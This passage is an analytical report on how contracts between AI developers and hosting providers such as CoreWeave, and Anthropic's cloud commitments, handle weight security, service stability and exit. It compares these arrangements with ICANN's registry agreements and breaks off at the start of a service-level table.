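# Contracts that bind frontier AI hosting providers to security, stability and continuity

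## What does it mean to bind an AI hosting provider by contract?

Companies that train the most capable AI models often run them on other companies' computers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents machines from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also agreed to rent from CoreWeave in April 2026. The deal is worth several billion dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

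A hosting provider, or host, is a company whose computers store or run a frontier model, whether or not it built the model. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually owns it. The most valuable thing on the host's machines is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier AI service gives users or businesses access to one of the most capable models over a network.

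A careless AI host can let thieves take a model's weights, and a failing one can cut off people who have never heard of it. Governments can respond with laws. The other tool is a contract, in which a host promises to behave in certain ways in return for something it wants, and another party gains the right to enforce the promise. Hosts already make such promises to their customers. It is harder to say whether they could also make them to a coordinator, a body that holds similar contracts with many hosts and uses them to enforce common duties. As far as the public record shows, no coordinator exists for AI hosting.

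### The contracts behind one request

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot to rebook a flight, and the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. The traveller has a contract with the airline through its terms of use. The airline sends the traveller's words to OpenAI and pays under OpenAI's business terms. According to an October 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, firms in the airline's position complain that they buy model access on standard terms they cannot realistically negotiate, and that they often learn of model changes and retirements no earlier than everyone else.

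OpenAI may then process the request on CoreWeave's machines, under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI. The two chief executives signed the agreement in May 2025, and CoreWeave filed a redacted copy with the US securities regulator. It covers "bare metal" service, in which CoreWeave supplies working machines and OpenAI runs its own software on them. CoreWeave (2025) announced that its contracts with OpenAI totaled about $22.4 billion by September 2025.

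CoreWeave leases some of its buildings. *Datacenter Lease Building 2* (2025) names a subsidiary of Applied Digital, a data centre builder, as CoreWeave's landlord. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites, puts CoreWeave's leases on the campus at 250 megawatts in May 2025 and 400 by August, with the first 50 megawatts ready for service that October. For a third building there, the landlord also obtained CoreWeave's *Unconditional Springing Guaranty of Payment and Performance* (2026), in which CoreWeave itself promises to guarantee the lease. OpenAI's work may well run in other buildings, but CoreWeave's use of any leased building would depend on a contract of this kind.

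In July 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan, led by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG, to buy and maintain the equipment for serving OpenAI. The terms give the banks considerable influence over the hosting contract. According to CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), CoreWeave had assigned part of an earlier OpenAI agreement, from March 2025, to a subsidiary that borrows the money. The borrowers need a lead bank's consent to change a material provision of their main project contracts in a way that matters to the lenders. They must also bill or collect at least 85 percent of the projected contract income over each three-month window, though new equity can cover a shortfall. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), which covers a separate loan of up to $3.1 billion, a serious breach of certain customer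 contracts triggers a "cash trap", which in loans of this kind usually means that spare cash stays in a locked account to protect the lenders.

Adding a new public duty to a hosting contract may require a bank's agreement as well as the host's and the developer's, because a duty that lets a customer stop paying or leave sooner affects the income that secures the bank's loan.

Almost every contract in this chain is between adjacent parties only. The traveller has no contract with OpenAI, let alone with CoreWeave, Applied Digital or MUFG. One possible exception is the "Interparty Agreement". Further OpenAI orders must refer to it to count under the loan, and its name suggests some direct terms between the lenders and the customer.

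### Four kinds of host

The chain depends on who does the hosting. Large clouds such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud rent out all kinds of computing and often have close partnerships with the developers they host. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave concentrate on AI computing. CoreWeave also borrows heavily against individual customer contracts, so losing a customer or missing a loan payment can threaten the host itself.

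Model-serving platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, sell a model's outputs without showing customers the machines it runs on. Because the provider controls the model's version and settings, a promise not to change them unannounced matters more there than on bare metal, where the customer controls the software.

Finally, some developers host themselves, as Google does with its Gemini models. There is then no hosting contract, because a company cannot make an enforceable promise to itself. Any contractual duty must be owed to an outsider, such as a customer, a government buyer or a coordinator. Many companies fall into more than one group. Meta, for example, runs its own data centres but also rents from CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, under a *Master Services Agreement*.

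### What a host could promise

A security duty obliges the provider to prevent theft, tampering and unauthorised access, and to report incidents. Under the OpenAI agreement, for example, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI in writing "without undue delay" if an unauthorised party accesses OpenAI's confidential information.

A stability duty requires a provider to keep a working service available, consistent and free of unannounced changes. For example, CoreWeave may not modify the agreed technical specifications of its service without OpenAI's prior written consent.

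A continuity duty requires the host to keep a service running, move it or close it safely when the host fails, leaves or loses its connection to the rest of the chain. If either side terminates CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave must keep providing the service for a transition period at OpenAI's expense. Extra conditions apply if the termination is over unpaid bills.

These duties can conflict. A host that immediately shuts down a compromised cluster protects the weights but interrupts the service, so a contract with both duties needs a rule for which one takes priority. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave owes all of these duties to OpenAI, so the traveller benefits only if OpenAI chooses to enforce them.

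### Breach, remedies and the outsider's problem

The traveller depends on OpenAI because of basic contract law. The rules below apply in common-law systems, including New York, whose law governs the OpenAI agreement.

A contract binds its parties, the people or companies that agreed to it. A party that fails to do what it promised is in breach. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to put the injured party where it would have been had the other side performed. A serious ("material") breach also lets the injured party end the contract, often only after a cure period, during which the other side can correct the breach. A court can order a party to perform, but generally does so only where money would be an inadequate substitute.

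Parties can adjust these rules in advance. They can agree on service credits, which are discounts on the bill when a host misses a promised service level, and they can cap liability. CoreWeave and OpenAI capped liability (the amounts are not public) and excluded claims for lost revenue, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and some other cases.

Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, a rule lawyers call privity. The traveller therefore cannot sue CoreWeave for breaking a promise to OpenAI, even if the outage caused the traveller serious harm.

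The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries. In *Lawrence v. Fox*, an 1859 New York case, Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay the money to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox did not pay, and the court let Lawrence sue although he had taken no part in the bargain. American courts now distinguish an intended beneficiary, to whom the parties meant to give an enforceable right, from an incidental one, who would merely benefit if the contract is performed. England adopted a similar rule by statute in 1999, but English parties commonly opt out with a single clause.

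The traveller is at best an incidental beneficiary. Nothing in the public text of the OpenAI agreement gives outsiders a right to sue. The parties could add a sentence naming users, or a public body, as intended beneficiaries, and it would be easy to draft. But the new right would generally be subject to the contract's existing limits, including the liability cap, and the parties can often amend it away until the beneficiary has accepted it or relied on it. A host would also want a high price for exposing itself to claims from millions of people.

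Outsiders also may not know what the host promised. CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to treat even the existence of their contract as confidential, and the filed version omits the service levels and the detailed security standards.

### Three ways to arrange the promises

At present, each customer signs a separate contract with its hosting provider. OpenAI and Meta, for example, each negotiate their own terms with CoreWeave. A rich customer with good lawyers can get strong protection this way, but that protection covers only its own losses, and the customer has no particular reason to press a claim that would mainly benefit others.

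A flow-down clause makes a contractor impose the same duty on its own suppliers. For example, CoreWeave may show OpenAI's confidential information only to subcontractors and suppliers that have accepted restrictions at least as strict as its own. If a supplier leaks the information, OpenAI ordinarily can't sue the supplier directly. It claims against CoreWeave, which then claims against the supplier. OpenAI is in a fairly strong position because CoreWeave accepted liability for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own. But such a claim is worth only what the contractor can pay, and a continuity duty matters most when the contractor has collapsed.

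Software buyers faced some of the same problems when software firms moved onto large clouds. Mondaq recounts that some sellers compared a cloud outage to a power cut, or argued that a customer should recover only what the seller itself recovered from the cloud provider. Customers pushed back, and over time the sellers built in redundancy, bought insurance or raised prices. For important AI deployments, a customer may now seek direct rights against the model developer in addition to its claims against the seller. These rights solve the privity problem, but each customer has to negotiate its own and needs enough leverage to get them.

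A coordinator would fix this more generally by signing a contract with every host. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has such contracts with the companies that run them. The coordinator could set the same terms for all hosts and enforce them even if no customer complained. Applying this model to AI hosting is an inference from other fields, and reading an actual hosting contract reveals two difficulties.

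One problem is that the ordinary measure of damages would cover only the coordinator's own losses. If a host goes down for a week, its customers lose a great deal but the coordinator loses almost nothing, so it would recover little. The coordinator would need other remedies in its contracts, such as fixed payments, but courts may refuse to enforce a payment that amounts to a penalty.

A private coordinator's instructions could also conflict with promises the host has already made. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only on listed grounds, including a law-enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, agreed maintenance, events outside its control and unpaid bills. An instruction from a private coordinator is not on the list, so a host that obeyed one could breach a contract worth billions. The coordinator would therefore need matching changes to the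 customer contracts, which the banks would scrutinize.

A statute avoids these problems because a legislature can impose it on companies that haven't agreed to it. Public officials usually enforce it, and companies generally cannot agree among themselves to ignore it.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it differs from a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two-party contracts | The two companies that sign | Either of them | They can waive or rewrite any term by agreement |
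| Flow-down clauses | Each supplier that accepts the clause | Usually the company one link above | One missing clause leaves every supplier below it free |
| Coordinator with a contract with every host | Each host that signs | The coordinator | A host can decline to sign, but one that signs can owe the same duty in every country where it operates |

A host can refuse to sign, so a coordinator needs to offer something the host wants or get help from government buyers or financial regulators who can make signing a condition of doing business.

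### Hosts as public guardians

The idea that hosts might have duties to the public came before the idea of binding them by contract. Its fullest early statement was *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that governments should place legal obligations on "compute providers", the firms that supply computing power for AI. Frontier models need enormous clusters of chips, few companies own such clusters, and each tends to serve several AI firms, so a government can oversee many developers through a handful of hosts. There are precedents in banks, which check customers' identities and keep records under money-laundering rules, and in airlines, which verify passengers and sometimes deny boarding.

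Heim and colleagues gave hosts four capacities:

- As securers, they protect models, data and trade secrets from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they keep high-level information on who used how much computing, which helps investigators after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether the customers' activities match the rules, for instance whether a deployed model has a required licence.
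- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off computing for customers who break the rules.

They thought much of this looked technically feasible. A host could probably use the billing and hardware data it already holds to tell large-scale training from everyday use of a model, and to count the computing each consumed. The host could not confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They called the proposal a conceptual model, not a finished policy.

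The OpenAI agreement gives CoreWeave only some of the roles that Heim and colleagues propose. CoreWeave is a securer and partly a record keeper, since it may compile statistics on its own performance, including how much capacity is in use. It mostly can't act as a verifier, because it may not look at OpenAI's data except where the law compels it. Its role as an enforcer is also limited. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully, CoreWeave can seek compensation for claims it faces as a result, but it has no right to terminate for that use. These limits don't refute the proposal, because its obligations would come from law and the agreement leaves CoreWeave free to obey the law. But a purely contractual version would have to undo terms that a powerful customer evidently cared about.

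The idea has survived in American law in a much narrower form. A 2023 executive order led the Commerce Department to propose "know your customer" rules for cloud providers. The rules would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain AI training by foreigners, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A policy database that collected the text of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* that March still listed the rule as unfinished.

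Export controls brought back customer checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms for selling certain chips to China. One condition is that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. In November the bureau went further with a rule on renting out chips, which requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must treat a foreign data centre's failure to provide enough information about its customers as a warning sign. Hosts already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes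 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The legal basis for the new rules may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had long advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside export control, and had backed a bill to give it the power to control it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January. It had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The rules make hosts check who their customers are and turn some of them away, but their purpose is to keep Chinese companies off American chips, not to protect weights or keep services running.

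*Beyond Training* (2026) extends the broader idea from training models to their everyday use, since the same companies host both. This matters because Heim and colleagues excluded services offering ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. That objection is weaker for frontier hosting than for clouds in general, because the customers are a few large companies.

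*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a customer refused by one host can spread its work across several, each of which sees only its own records. But this is a reason to have a coordinator, which could add up the hosts' records if the customers' confidentiality terms allowed it.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable machines can run the model, and *Beyond Training* reports the argument that this makes control through a few large clouds partly obsolete. The problem is greater for contracts, because the host may need nothing from the developer beyond a standard public licence, so a coordinator would have to persuade the host to sign without the developer's help.

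## What do AI developers' hosting contracts already promise?

Any duty a coordinator imposed would have to fit around the promises hosts have already made to their customers. Two CoreWeave contracts show those promises in detail, one signed with Meta in December 2023 and the other with OpenAI in May 2025. CoreWeave redacted most of the numbers and published only the exhibits' titles. The remaining text still allows a clause-by-clause comparison, which shows that OpenAI got a much better deal than Meta.

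Meta was by far the richer customer, so wealth doesn't guarantee a customer strong protection. The products may explain part of the difference, since Meta's agreement covers CoreWeave's general cloud services and OpenAI's covers bare machines. Meta also had its own data centres to fall back on, so it may have cared less about the terms.

### Who may interrupt or change the service

Under the Meta agreement, CoreWeave may suspend the service at any time, in its "sole discretion", for emergency maintenance, to protect the security or integrity of its network, or to obey a government demand. It owes Meta nothing for the interruption. Network security is a broad ground, and CoreWeave must warn Meta in advance only when a government demands the suspension.

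OpenAI's contract has a closed list of grounds on which CoreWeave may suspend service, with no general exception for security. If CoreWeave suspects that an intruder has entered the cluster, the visible text lets it suspend service only if OpenAI asks. When CoreWeave suspends on a listed ground, it must tell OpenAI immediately, share what it knows and restart as soon as it reasonably can. If the cause is a law-enforcement order, it must also help OpenAI challenge the order. OpenAI generally stops paying for the missing service, unless its own breach caused the suspension.

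So Meta's contract lets the host decide when to sacrifice continuity for security, while OpenAI's leaves that decision to the developer. The host may see an attack on its network first, but the developer knows what is running on the machines and how much harm an interruption would do. The difference would also matter if a coordinator told CoreWeave to isolate a compromised cluster. CoreWeave could probably obey under Meta's terms by treating the order as network protection, but OpenAI's list does not include that ground.

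OpenAI also has more control than Meta over changes to its service. CoreWeave may change or remove even important features of Meta's service if it makes commercially reasonable efforts to give notice, and to consult Meta before a removal. But it needs OpenAI's consent to change the agreed technical specifications, unless it is swapping in equivalent parts and the swap doesn't delay delivery or reduce performance, security or availability. If OpenAI refuses consent, the companies must meet within ten days to find an alternative.

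OpenAI's veto covers only the machines. It protects OpenAI from unexpected changes by CoreWeave, but it doesn't protect an airline that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model when OpenAI changes that model.

### Security, and who pays for more of it

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires it to follow the unpublished security exhibit and protect OpenAI's systems at least as rigorously as its own. CoreWeave must also keep up with recognised standards for comparable cloud companies, such as SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's controls) and international standards from ISO. Because the contract refers to industry standards in general, CoreWeave's security obligations should become stricter as those standards do.

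If OpenAI wants more than this, it has to order it as a new feature and pay the cost plus a margin. CoreWeave must supply the feature unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable. This is commercially reasonable, because a host that had to fund every customer's security requests would recover the money through its prices.

But it means OpenAI decides how much extra security to buy, and OpenAI will presumably buy only what is worth the price to itself. Suppose another $50 million of security would prevent $30 million in expected losses to OpenAI and $100 million in expected harm to people attacked by criminals using a stolen model. Society would benefit from the purchase, but OpenAI would lose $20 million. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would make OpenAI bear some of the harm to others, though probably not all of it.

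Meta's security terms are weaker too. CoreWeave must follow industry practice, encrypt data in storage and in transit, and comply with its own unpublished security exhibit. It also warrants that it won't "materially decrease" the service's security. CoreWeave can refuse any additional security measures Meta requests.

A security promise is more useful if the customer can check it. Neither visible text contains an express right to audit CoreWeave, although an exhibit could. OpenAI may ask for information about the security standards. It may also run penetration tests on CoreWeave's systems if it takes reasonable care not to cause a real incident. Any downtime from these tests doesn't count against CoreWeave. A good penetration test can find holes that a questionnaire would miss, but it reveals little about things such as how carefully the host vets its staff.

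Meta can ask reasonable questions about CoreWeave's privacy and security practices. If CoreWeave doesn't cooperate, Meta may cut off its access to Meta's data. This remedy is strong in principle, but a company running its models on CoreWeave's machines could hardly use it without stopping its own work.

### After a break-in

Both contracts require CoreWeave to report security incidents, but CoreWeave blacked out the deadline in both. The only visible deadline in OpenAI's contract applies to OpenAI, which must report an incident affecting CoreWeave within 72 hours.

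The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In OpenAI's contract, an incident includes unauthorised access to OpenAI's confidential information, whatever the cause, and a break-in at a subcontractor's facility associated with that information, even if the intruder takes nothing. But the visible definition doesn't seem to cover a break-in to CoreWeave's own network that fails to reach OpenAI's information. OpenAI might therefore never hear about a failed attack that showed how a later one could succeed.

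After an incident, CoreWeave must preserve evidence, cooperate with OpenAI's investigation and draw up a plan to stop it happening again. A coordinator could copy these useful duties almost word for word.

Under Meta's contract, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to tell any third party about an incident, including regulators and the people affected, unless data protection rules require the disclosure. CoreWeave may still make statements that the law requires, but it can't volunteer a warning to another host with the same weakness, so a coordinator would want this clause removed. Most results of OpenAI's security tests are also CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI finds a flaw in equipment that many hosts use, it may need CoreWeave's permission to warn them.

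### What the host pays when it fails

Both contracts set one liability cap for ordinary claims and another for security failures. The amounts are secret, but the security cap is probably higher, since there would otherwise be little reason to have a separate one.

Some claims have no cap, including claims for breach of confidentiality. If thieves copied a model's weights because CoreWeave had neglected its security, the developer would therefore want to claim breach of confidentiality. Meta can't do this, because its contract with CoreWeave states that a security breach is not a confidentiality breach. The public text of OpenAI's contract has no such sentence. OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave failed in its duty to keep confidential information from outsiders. CoreWeave would reply that the security cap exists for exactly this case, and the outcome could be worth billions of dollars for a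 frontier model.

Both contracts generally exclude liability for lost revenue. Meta's also excludes losses from business interruption and the cost of "cover" (buying a substitute service elsewhere). The visible list of exclusions in OpenAI's contract doesn't mention cover, so OpenAI has a better chance of recovering that cost. Meta's contract warrants that the service's security won't decline materially and that the service will work as documented. If either warranty is breached, Meta's only remedies are to end the contract and get back its prepaid fees.

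The smaller terms mostly favour OpenAI as well:

| Matter | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | At least five business days' notice, or 24 hours for critical work | One 48-hour window a quarter if needed, plus shorter windows and emergency work |
| Events outside CoreWeave's control | Excuse CoreWeave only if it could not reasonably work around them; disaster-recovery duties continue | Include regional power shortages and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic |
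| Outsiders' lawsuits against the customer | CoreWeave covers many kinds, including claims over its negligence or its breach of the security standards | CoreWeave covers claims that the service infringes intellectual property or contractual rights |
| Subcontractors | Need approval for core work, unless they are CoreWeave affiliates | Need approval for any work, and must accept all the duties that apply to them |

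Meta's contract has the stronger flow-down clause, but OpenAI's gives much better protection against lawsuits. That protection is the only visible way harm to outsiders could cost CoreWeave money. If users sued OpenAI over a leak caused by CoreWeave's poor security, CoreWeave would have to pay OpenAI's resulting costs, up to the security cap. But the users would first need a good claim against OpenAI.

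### What 99.9 percent availability buys

The service levels are in the unpublished exhibits, so nobody outside the deals knows how much downtime CoreWeave is allowed. Public clouds generally publish standard terms for smaller customers. These usually promise that the service will be available for a certain percentage of each month and offer a service credit if it isn't. The customer often has to claim the credit, which is commonly the only remedy.

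Hosts often express such a promise as 99.9 percent availability. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the host could be down for 43.2 of them, whether in one outage or in 43 outages of about a minute each. At 99 percent, it could be down for 7.2 hours.

Maintenance exceptions can allow more downtime than the uptime percentage does. In a 90-day quarter, a 99.9 percent target allows about 2 hours and 10 minutes of downtime. Meta's contract allows 48 hours of maintenance per quarter, about 22 times as long, and CoreWeave isn't liable for any damages from these interruptions. If the service-level exhibit also excludes planned maintenance from the uptime calculation, CoreWeave could meet a 99.9 percent target in a quarter when the service was off for two days.

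Suppose a developer pays a host $10 million a month to serve its model, and the host owes a flat 10 percent credit, or $1 million, if availability falls below 99.9 percent. Whether that is a lot depends on what the developer earns from the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion and its cost of serving customers at $2.38 billion, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of cost. At that ratio, the $10 million bill supports about $68 million of revenue a month, or about $94,000 an hour.

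| Downtime in the month | Availability | Service credit | Developer's lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | 99.90% | None | $68,000 |
| 1 hour | 99.86% | $1 million | $94,000 |
| 10 hours | 98.61% | $1 million | $940,000 |
| 24 hours | 96.67% | $1 million | $2.3 million |
| 3 days | 90.00% | $1 million | $6.8 million |

The credit would more than cover the developer's lost revenue for outages of up to about ten and a half hours. The loss might be smaller than estimated, since some customers would come back later and the developer might shift work to another host. For long outages the credit is far too small, and because it is flat, it gives the host no further reason to restore service quickly once it has missed the target. Many published schedules address this by raising the credit in steps.

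The table omits some losses. The developer may lose customers for good, or pay a high price for emergency capacity. The airline has to bring in staff to rebook passengers by hand, and a traveller may miss a flight. The host pays the credit to the developer, and a contract of this kind doesn't require the developer to pass it on.

Service credits also don't cover the theft of model weights. If someone copies the weights without disrupting the service, availability for the month is still 100 percent and the customer receives no credit.

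### Leaving the host

Either side can end OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave over an uncorrected material breach. The length of the cure period is secret, but it can run longer if the party in breach has started to fix the problem and is still making its best efforts. OpenAI can also cancel an order and recover its unused prepayments if an event outside CoreWeave's control stops the service for 30 days in a row.

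The transition period is OpenAI's most valuable protection on exit. CoreWeave must give at least two weeks' written notice of the date it will finally stop providing service, and that date can't fall before a minimum period has passed. CoreWeave blacked out the length of that period. The visible text of Meta's contract has no transition period, and Meta must export any data it wants to keep before the contract expires. If CoreWeave ends the contract because of Meta's breach, Meta owes the fees for the whole remaining term, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or renting them to someone else.

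Both contracts also let a customer leave if CoreWeave enters insolvency proceedings, but that is little help to a customer with nowhere else to run its model. An early warning would be more useful. OpenAI must notify CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. CoreWeave continuously promises that it is not insolvent, but the visible text doesn't require it to warn OpenAI that it is running short of cash.

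### Anthropic's hosts

Anthropic's hosting contracts are not public, but it disclosed some of their terms as part of its stock market listing. Most of what is known comes from its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, and from later amendments.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and, Sean adds, fails to correct it. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also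 cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

These terms limit what Anthropic can do about a mediocre host. A series of short outages, each followed by a credit, might never amount to a material breach unless the contract sets a threshold for one. Anthropic could move its work to another host, but it would still owe the minimum payment.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic has been moving large customers onto fixed multi-year deals. If a host's service is very poor for a month, Anthropic may therefore lose customers long before it leaves the host. Anthropic has a strong reason to care about stability but little power to press the host to provide it.

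The SpaceX deal has the opposite problem, because either side can easily leave. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029 for computing capacity, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. But after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the first site, Colossus 1, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to find somewhere else for the work.

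The short notice apparently suited the host, SpaceX. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, described an earlier version of the deal at $1.25 billion a month that also allowed exit on 90 days' notice. Later amendments raised the price and pushed back the first date for giving notice, but kept the 90-day exit.

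Replacing this capacity quickly would be hard. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand exceeds its computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects only about $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027, so most of it would come too late to replace SpaceX in the spring. Anthropic's best protection is probably technical. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single host can take all of them offline.

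Anthropic also depends on some of its hosts for sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the large clouds, which its prospectus calls "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". An earlier draft of the prospectus warned that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A developer in this position may hesitate to enforce a contract aggressively against a company that also brings it customers.

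### What the filings leave out

The published disclosures about Anthropic mostly concern money and exit, and don't show what Amazon, Google or Microsoft promised about protecting Claude's weights or reporting a break-in. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits that came with the prospectus. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud hosting contract. SpaceX didn't file its contract with Anthropic either. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit when the US securities regulator's staff asked about this.

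These gaps exist because securities law is meant to inform investors. A company may black out a term that it treats as private and that is not material, meaning not important to an investor. The number of hours CoreWeave has to report a stolen model may well be immaterial to its shareholders, but it would matter a great deal to a government trying to contain the theft.

Other documents may override the contract text that CoreWeave published. If the documents in OpenAI's contract conflict, the order forms take precedence, then the exhibits, then the body of the agreement, which is the part that is public. In Meta's contract, the body takes precedence over the exhibits, but an order form still overrides it. Some of Meta's weak terms may therefore be stronger in practice, and some of OpenAI's strong terms may be weaker.

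### Who has no one at the table

OpenAI's contract shows that a determined customer can secure quite demanding duties through two-party bargaining: a veto over changes, narrow grounds for suspension, a right to test security and a transition period on exit. A developer also wants many of the same things as its users, because it loses money in an outage and has strong reason to protect its weights from theft. For routine outages, a well-drafted contract between host and developer may give users most of what they need.

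The developer's interests differ from other people's when it can settle for less than they would want. OpenAI could agree to a cheaper service with more downtime, or drop a claim in return for a payment, without asking the airline or the traveller. It could also decide that protection against a foreign intelligence service costs too much. The people whom a stolen model might harm have no say in that decision, and most of them will never know about it.

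The contracts also leave out other hosts, which often use the same chips and software as CoreWeave, so a flaw in one company's systems may exist in all of them. A prompt warning could help them more than any compensation, but neither CoreWeave nor its customers have promised to give one, and the confidentiality terms often restrict such warnings. A coordinator that wanted to change this would need hosts to report incidents and near misses to it directly, and developers to release the hosts from their confidentiality terms.

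## How does the domain name system enforce stability through contracts?

The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Suppose a bakery wants the name bakery.web. It buys the name from a registrar, a retailer of domain names. The registrar records the sale with the registry, the company that runs the database of every name with that ending. Verisign is the registry for both .web and .com.

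ICANN, an American non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the domain name system. It accredits registrars and signs a contract with the registry for each generic top-level domain, such as .web. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) with Verisign for .web took effect on 22 July 2026. The agreement lets ICANN measure Verisign's service and, if it fails badly enough, hand .web to another operator.

### Why a registry signs

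When someone types bakery.web into a browser, their computer has to find the servers that hold the .web database. The root zone, the internet's top-level directory, lists the addresses of those servers. If .web has no entry there, the lookup fails and nobody can reach any .web site. Under the agreement, ICANN designates Verisign as the operator of .web, and the ending can enter the root zone once Verisign has completed ICANN's tests. A company that refused to sign would be selling names that didn't work, which gives ICANN a hold over operators that nobody has over AI hosts.

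Verisign gets the right to run .web for ten years, and the contract renews unless Verisign commits serious or repeated breaches. It pays ICANN $25,000 a year, plus 25 cents for each year of registration it sells once sales pass 50,000. Verisign does not own .web and loses the right to run it when the contract ends.

Some duties pass down the chain. Verisign may sell only through accredited registrars, and it must require them to ban customers from uses such as phishing and spreading malware. Any subcontractor that runs part of .web must accept Verisign's own obligations. But the agreement states that it creates no obligation to registrars or name holders, so if .web goes down, the bakery can't sue Verisign under this contract. The bakery depends on ICANN to act, much as the airline's traveller depends on OpenAI.

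### Changing every contract at once

ICANN can add a duty to many registries' contracts at the same time, whereas Meta would have to renegotiate its contract with CoreWeave to add a new security duty.

Registries agree in advance to follow "consensus policies", which ICANN's community of companies, users and other interested groups may adopt later. These can cover the system's security and stability, but they can't set prices or change the grounds for termination. In an emergency, two-thirds of ICANN's board can impose a temporary policy straight away. The board must reaffirm it every 90 days, and it lapses after a year unless it has become a consensus policy.

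ICANN can also propose an amendment to all the registries whose contracts allow it. The amendment passes if registries that pay two-thirds of the fees support it and it also wins a majority with one vote per domain ending. Large and small registries therefore can't force changes on each other. If the registries reject an amendment, the board can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote, but only for a "substantial and compelling" reason in the public interest and after further consultation. The board can't use this power to raise ICANN's fees. A registry that dislikes the result can challenge it in arbitration or leave on 180 days' notice.

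This gives a private body a lot of power over other companies' contracts. But without something like it, the duties would become outdated, or each registry could hold out for its own terms.

### Measuring the service

ICANN monitors the service with its own probes, which are test computers around the world that query each .web server every minute. The service counts as down when at least 51 percent of the probes find it unavailable, and ICANN discards the result if fewer than 20 probes are active. Verisign must not treat the probes better than ordinary users. ICANN also has its own test registrar, which checks the system for registering names.

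The agreement sets monthly targets and, for the most important functions, emergency thresholds:

| Function | Monthly target | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
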